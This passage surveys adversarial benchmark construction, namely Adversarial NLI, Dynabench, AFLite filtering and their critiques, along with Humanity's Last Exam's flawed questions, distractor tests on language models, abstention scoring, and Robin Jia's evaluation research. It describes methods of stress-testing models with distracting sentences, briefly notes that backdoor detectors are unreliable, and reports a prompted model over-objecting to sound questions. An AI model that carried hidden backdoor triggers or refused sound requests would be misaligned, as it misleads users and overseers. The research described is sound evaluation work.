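Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. Workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor, in the other two. Each new model had trained on the earlier rounds. The share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied texts. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. After training on all three rounds and older data, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing would score 33%. It scored 92.6% on SNLI, the older benchmark.

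Nie and colleagues say they took inspiration from a game in which workers train software agents over several rounds, and from the Build It Break It contest. They mention Jia and Liang only when they review related work.

### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website. A visitor writes an example, sees the model's prediction immediately and can explain why the model might have failed. Other people check the examples that fooled the model. When models improve, the organizers start a new round against a stronger one. This makes Dynabench a dynamic benchmark, meant to keep top scores from getting too high to measure progress.

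Dynabench opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, hate speech detection and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral). For sentiment, some workers edited a sentence from a real review until the model misjudged it, and their sentences were more varied than those that others wrote from scratch. For hate speech, annotators also made small edits that reversed the correct label, and Kiela and colleagues cite contrast sets in connection with these edits.

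Dynabench reports that 33% to 44% of the examples, depending on the task, were verified model errors. Kiela and colleagues took this to show that NLP was "far from solved", but the error rate is hard to interpret. Dynabench gives a rate of 33.2% for natural language inference (NLI), while Nie and colleagues give 9.5% for the whole of Adversarial NLI, the dataset that supplied nearly all of Dynabench's NLI examples. The two papers probably counted attempts differently.

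Jia was one of nineteen authors. The paper cites his 2017 attack in one sentence, as one of many examples of how models fail. It also argues that worst cases matter more than average ones for systems in critical uses. Jia had made a similar argument in his dissertation the year before, but the paper does not credit the argument to any one author. The design builds on Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*, a 2020 project in which Max Bartolo and colleagues had workers write SQuAD-style questions against three models.

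Dynabench's developers soon extended the platform. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which Jia also co-wrote, let model developers upload whole models, which the platform scored on speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks. Two of the experiments described below used Dynabench's software to test the platform's own premise.

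### Filtering out the easy examples

Adversarial filtering needs no new writing. It starts with a finished dataset or a pool of candidates, and a program discards whatever a model finds easy. Zellers and colleagues used an early version to build SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but it had to retrain a model at every step. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, AFLite, in *WinoGrande* (2019). It works as follows:

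1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small sample of the data, then set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the vectors in one part and let it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct. If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, the score is

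$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number $k$, provided that they reach a threshold $\tau$. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than $k$ examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Suppose an example was in the prediction part 50 times and the classifiers labelled it correctly 45 times. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 the program may remove it. The reasoning is that a simple classifier should not be able to label an example so reliably unless the data contain a shortcut. However, an example can also be predictable because the original model has learned the skill it requires.

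Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used AFLite to filter SNLI from about 550,000 examples down to 182,000. Accuracy was 62% on the filtered version, compared with 92% on the original. They also tested models on HANS, where a model does badly if it assumes that sentences with shared words agree in meaning. Training on the smaller set raised accuracy on the three kinds of misleading sentence in HANS from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on some other tests. Le Bras and colleagues cite Jia and Liang for the problem of accuracy dropping on unfamiliar inputs, not for the method.

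### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to both adversarial collection and adversarial filtering. They agree that standard benchmarks are failing, and cite Jia and Liang as evidence. But they want a benchmark to be valid, meaning that a clearly higher score is strong evidence of greater skill at the task. Selecting questions that a model fails does not ensure this.

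Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with no failures in common. On a test made of A's 100 failures, A would score 0% and B would score 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Model C, which fails 200 of the 1,000 questions but none of the ones A fails, would also score 100%, despite being worse than A. A developer could therefore top the ranking with a model that is "different without being better".

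Bowman and Dahl also argue that selection removes skills from the test. If the model used to select questions handles dates well, few questions about dates remain, and a later model that handles dates badly loses few points.

Kiela and colleagues concede much of this. They call unnatural data "a real risk" and admit that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet. They propose having the writers work against several different models, and scoring new models on every past round as well as on good fixed tests. Old rounds still test for weaknesses that later models have overcome, but they test few of the abilities the first model already had. Only the fixed tests can cover those abilities. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional adversarial contests alongside a conventional benchmark, so the two sides' proposals are closer than their arguments suggest.

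The disagreement over cost is harder to resolve. Bowman and Dahl want larger and more reliable ordinary tests, and they use a 2020 analysis that Jia co-wrote to show how large the tests need to be. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial selection saves money by leaving out questions that every model gets right, but the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample of the task.

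### The model that chooses the questions

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how adversarial filtering affects model rankings. They filtered the test examples of four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn, and scored all 18 on every version. Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for almost every model. But nearly every model fell several places in the rankings when that same pretrained model had been used for the filtering, and none rose.

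The rankings also changed with the choice of filtering model, even apart from this penalty. On MNLI, an NLI dataset that covers more genres than SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered the test. Because all the scores then fell between about 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On two common-sense datasets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. This part of the problem therefore seems to come from making a test too hard for every model, and a milder filter might avoid it.

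Filtering also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Combining several filtering models might reduce the unfairness to any one model, but it would not solve this problem, which appeared with every filtering model. Adversarial NLI is partly protected from it because people checked every test example.

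The Adversarial NLI scores show that selecting examples a model fails puts that kind of model at a disadvantage. After training on the first round and older data, BERT scored 32.6% on the second round, about the same as guessing. The kind of RoBERTa model that the writers had faced scored only 19.3%, although it beat BERT by more than four points on MNLI. Nie and colleagues had switched between several RoBERTa models during the writing, but these differed mainly in the random settings of their training, which evidently did not add enough variety to remove the disadvantage. Dynabench's next NLI round used two different architectures.

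Phang and colleagues do not reject adversarial tests, but they advise researchers to evaluate many models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to select its questions. In the 2017 attack, this objection does not apply to AddOneSent, which chose its distractors without using a model. AddSent tailored its distractors to each model, so it is better for finding a model's weaknesses than for ranking models.

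### Does training on failures help elsewhere?

Questions that models fail could still be good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions with no model, against BERT, or against ELECTRA, another pretrained model. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages. Workers facing a model earned a bonus for each question it answered incorrectly.

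For the comparison with BERT, the team used this material to build three training sets of 11,300 questions each. One held only questions that had fooled BERT, another a random sample of everything the same writers had produced, and the third ordinary questions. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The bottom row gives results on a test from *Beat the AI*, whose questions workers wrote to fool RoBERTa.

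| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT, % | Random choice from the same writers, % | Ordinary questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on the adversarial test than models trained on ordinary questions, but generally did worse on other datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve datasets from other sources after training on ordinary questions. An exception for RoBERTa was DROP, which was also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on a random sample of questions from writers who had tried to fool BERT, and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions.

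Much of the damage came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. On SQuAD, using a random selection of the questions written to fool it, whether or not they succeeded, recovered 9.3 of the 13.8 points that separated the successful questions from ordinary ones. A possible reason is that fewer of the successful questions were about dates. In equal-sized samples, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random selection and 50 among those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers asked about them less often. This is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl describe, and here it weakened the training data.

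Kaushik and colleagues had run only one round. Wallace, Williams, Jia and a fourth colleague ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). They used just ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly, and compared three groups of writers. One group worked without a model, one faced a fixed model, and one faced a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements for NLI. The test was about 1,000 new statements that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

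Ordinary examples gave the best results after the first four rounds, but their benefit soon levelled off. By round twenty, the model trained on examples from the retrained-model group scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%. A different model, ALBERT, also did better with the retrained-model group's examples, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% for ordinary ones. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value over the long run.

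The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest, since both found that ordinary data train better models when collection is brief. In a single round, writers concentrate on a few of the model's weaknesses and neglect what it already does well. Over many rounds, retraining fixes those weaknesses and writers have to find others, so the data cover more. But retraining cannot be the full explanation, because twenty rounds against the fixed model also produced better results than ordinary writing. The bonus for fooling a model, or the hundreds of examples per passage, may also have helped.

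The experiments also tested different kinds of generalization. Wallace and colleagues found better performance on new statements about familiar passages, but none of their three datasets made a clear difference on HANS and part of MNLI, which use other texts. Their results therefore show that adversarial data can help outside adversarial tests, but not that such data make a model robust to a change of source. Kaushik and colleagues had found losses on that harder test.

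For *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues, again including Jia, trained a text generator on questions from SQuAD and adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*. Their program picked possible answers in Wikipedia passages, generated a question for each one, then discarded doubtful pairs or corrected their answers. Adding these questions to the training data improved results on nine of the twelve datasets in the collection that Kaushik and colleagues had used. It also cut the rate at which crowdworkers fooled the model from 17.6% to 8.8%.

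This seems to contradict the randomized experiment, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bartolo and colleagues added a large amount of new data to a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, while Kaushik and colleagues compared equal amounts of the two kinds. When Bartolo's team held the amount fixed, at about 87,600 generated questions, the trade-off between adversarial and ordinary performance reappeared. Models trained on questions from a generator that had seen only adversarial examples scored 33.3 F1 on the test written against RoBERTa and 80.1 on SQuAD. With a generator trained only on SQuAD, the scores were 22.3 and 82.6. A generator trained on both led to the best SQuAD score, 84.7, but only 28.8 on the adversarial test.

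## How far does this work carry over to large language models?

Large language models still show the weaknesses that Jia studied, but the strongest models show them much less often. Irrelevant sentences cause some errors, and models often answer questions that they should challenge or decline. Test makers now commonly screen questions against models to make a test hard, but such tests can stop being hard within two years, and the screening lets faulty questions through.

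### How long a hard test lasts

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score on each benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$, and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce on a test of $n$ questions:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

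The index $S$ is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly equal scores. Akhtar and colleagues count a value of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on the formula for the standard error, which divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the usual $n$ to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top score on a 10,000-question test is 90% and the fifth is 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the usual formula the index is practically zero, because a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is very unlikely to be luck. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ordering is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

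Age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The result for size partly follows from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also cite Dynabench as an example of how adversarial or regularly updated tests resist saturation, but this is a judgement about design, not a measured effect. They cite BIG-Bench too, although they had excluded it from their data because it lacked an up-to-date leaderboard.

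*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses "saturated" differently. It treats a benchmark as less saturated when a model's score rises more steadily during training. A benchmark could do well on this measure and still fail to separate the five best fully trained models.

Models can also quickly reach near-perfect scores on expert-written tests. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, as an example of one that had lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on its third version, ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

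### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE, 2025), which has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organized it with nearly 1,000 contributors. *Nature* published it in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

Contributors tried each question on several leading models. A question went to human reviewers only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and two rounds of expert review reduced these to the final set. The HLE paper cites Dynabench and Adversarial NLI among earlier tests with several stages of filtering. It does not cite Jia and Liang, so its documented link to Jia is through Dynabench.

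At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organizers acknowledge that scores were low partly by design, because they had tried to remove questions that models could answer. Scores then rose quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the record was 48.4% by 12 February 2026, set by Gemini 3 Deep Think, and puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists HLE among its "legacy" tests in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index instead uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond.

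HLE also asked models how confident they were. The calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was between 73% and 89%. The organizers took this as a sign that models fail to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the screening exaggerates the problem. A model that is 90% confident about each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. On a test made only of the 100 questions it missed, it would still be 90% confident but would score zero. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how overconfident the screening models were on ordinary questions.

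A more serious problem is that models also "fail" a question when its official answer is wrong. If five of 100 submitted questions have wrong answers and models solve 80% of the sound ones, the screening keeps 19 sound questions and probably all five faulty ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers have to catch the faulty questions, in subjects where few people can check the answers.

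Many flawed questions got through. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions and had several models solve them independently as an extra check. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The other 1,832 did not necessarily have wrong answers, because the uncertain group includes questions the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle. The effect on scores is more informative. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If those questions produced nearly all the gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

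Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and their use of models as checkers could have biased some revisions towards answers that models tend to rate as correct. However, another team found a similar problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers closely examined 99 multi-step HLE physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who made no mistakes would score about 84% on that set. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, assumes a limit of $10^7$ cycles, although $10^6$ is equally standard.

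### Did years of work on SQuAD produce wider progress?

A study that Jia co-wrote suggests that researchers do not waste their effort when they compete over one benchmark. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee, Jia and Liang (2023) compared how 32 benchmarks ranked 20 ways of building a question-answering system. They call two benchmarks concurrent if their rankings are similar.

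Benchmarks written by people mostly ranked methods similarly, even when their passages and questions were very different. Smaller versions of these benchmarks and some program-generated tests also gave similar rankings. The improvements researchers found while competing on SQuAD were therefore real improvements in method.

This finding conflicts less with the 2017 attack than it seems to, because Liu and colleagues trained each system afresh on each benchmark's own data. Their result shows that designs that did better on SQuAD usually did better elsewhere too, but it doesn't show that a system trained on SQuAD would work elsewhere. A design can rank first on every benchmark and still be misled by distractors on all of them. The finding is also harder to apply to large language models, since developers usually test one trained model on many tasks instead of retraining it for each.

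### Distractors in mathematics problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested distractors in school arithmetic problems instead of Wikipedia paragraphs, adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem. Of the original problems that models could solve with standard prompts, no more than 18% were still solved correctly across all types of added sentence. This measure is strict because, as with AddSent, one wrong answer among many versions of a problem counts as a failure. Shi and colleagues cite Jia's 2017 attack as evidence that distracting sentences impair question-answering systems.

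Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) included a similar test in *GSM-Symbolic*. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

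The kiwi example is less clear-cut than the distractor about Jeff Dean. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a pupil might also subtract the five smaller kiwis. Jia and Liang could largely rule out the possibility that people would make the same mistakes on their test, because they gave people the same altered paragraphs.

Distracting sentences can cause errors even when they contain no numbers. For *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for such sentences, then tested them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Adding the plainly irrelevant sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. But a strong model's error rate on such problems can double and still be low, so this is a much smaller failure than the 2017 collapse in performance.

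Researchers who build such tests still have to show that their added text does not change the correct answer. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of question answering with misleading context, includes an audit of 150 items by six people, who confirmed one faulty item. It was unclear whether "Jamie Elliott" in the question was the "James Harry Elliott" in the accompanying text. The auditors assumed the source facts were correct and checked only how the items had been put together.

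The newest results for current models come from a broader test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Much like Jia's work, the test checks whether a model that succeeds once still succeeds after a small change, though it is not mainly about distractors.

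The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, which requires success across a whole family of prompts, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Unrelated errors would explain much of this gap, since a model that gets 97% of prompts right would get all four prompts in a family right about 89% of the time if its errors were unrelated. More notably, the best models still miss 2% to 4% of questions chosen for being easy. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

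The gap between models and people that AddSent revealed has mostly closed on simple text tasks. The remaining errors matter most where a system handles many requests without supervision. At a 3% error rate per step, a 20-step task has about a 46% chance of at least one mistake, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

### Knowing when not to answer

Getting models to abstain when they should has proved harder. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested 20 leading models for *AbstentionBench*. Its 20 datasets contain questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. SQuAD 2.0 is one of them, so Jia's unanswerable questions are still used to test models. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, with declines even in mathematics and science, the subjects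 that such training emphasizes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the scoring of benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score from answering becomes

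$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, for example, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain.

By this standard, SQuAD 2.0 solved only part of the problem, because a wrong guess on an answerable question scored no lower than abstaining. This may help explain why training on it did little to help models recognize their own mistakes.

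Some evaluators have begun to score errors separately. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on a set of 3,000 questions and 5% on avoiding false answers to the same questions. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, which counts only correct answers.

Jia's own recent work on the subject concerns medical advice. For *Cancer-Myth*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, including Jia, first asked three cancer physicians to assess models' replies to real patients' questions. The replies were generally accurate, but the models often missed false assumptions in the questions. For instance, a patient might wrongly believe that their cancer has no treatment and ask how to cope. A helpful reply has to correct the assumption before giving advice.

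To study this, the team used a language model to turn common myths about cancer into patients' questions. They kept the questions that a target model answered without properly correcting the myth, and physicians then checked these questions. The final set has 585 questions. Another language model graded each reply 1 if it fully corrected the false assumption, 0 if it partly corrected it and −1 if it missed it. No model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, fully corrected more than 43% of the assumptions.

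The 43% result shows that models newer than the ones used to select the questions still had the weakness. It does not estimate how often patients get a safe reply, because the team selected questions that models had failed. In a follow-up experiment, an optimized warning in the prompt raised the rate to 80%, but the model then objected to false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that contained none. SQuAD 2.0 guards against the same overcorrection by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions.

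### Jia's current work on evaluation

The full name of Jia's group, the ALLeGRo Lab, still includes "robustness", but the group now also studies what models memorize and whether the tools for evaluating them work.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can raise the model's score. Outsiders usually cannot tell by how much, because they don't know what the data contained. In *Hubble* (2026), Wei, Godbole and colleagues, including Jia, removed this uncertainty by training pairs of models on the same large collection of text and inserting chosen material, including test sets, into the data for one model in each pair. The main release has eight models, with one or eight billion parameters. Models memorized text that appeared a given number of times more easily when the whole collection was smaller. They could also forget text that appeared only early in training.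 A leaked test set may therefore distort one model's score far more than another's. However, the Hubble models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in leading systems is unknown.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) used 11 datasets to test five automatic graders that judge whether a text is faithful to its sources. The graders often disagreed with each other and misjudged how well whole systems performed. They were biased against heavily paraphrased answers and answers that drew on distant parts of a document. Godbole and Jia advise users to check such a grader by hand on their own kind of text before relying on it. Their warning is relevant to *Cancer-Myth*, where a model graded free-form replies. It is less worrying for HLE, where the grading model only has to compare a short answer with the official one.

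In 2025, Jia and other colleagues similarly concluded that software for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, is less reliable than standard benchmarks suggest.

Jia explained the purpose of this research in the abstract for a June 2025 talk at the University of Chicago. He wrote that the wide use of large language models "places a responsibility on the AI research community" to study and understand them rigorously (UChicago CS, *Auditing, Understanding, and Evaluating Large Language Models*, 2025). The talk covered ways to detect copyrighted text in training data, the internal workings of models, and their strengths and weaknesses in medicine and robotics. Jia has also worked on measurement problems in law, including a 2024 paper with Johnny Wei and Frederike Zufall on how to define the "accuracy" of content moderation under the European Union's Digital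 Services Act.
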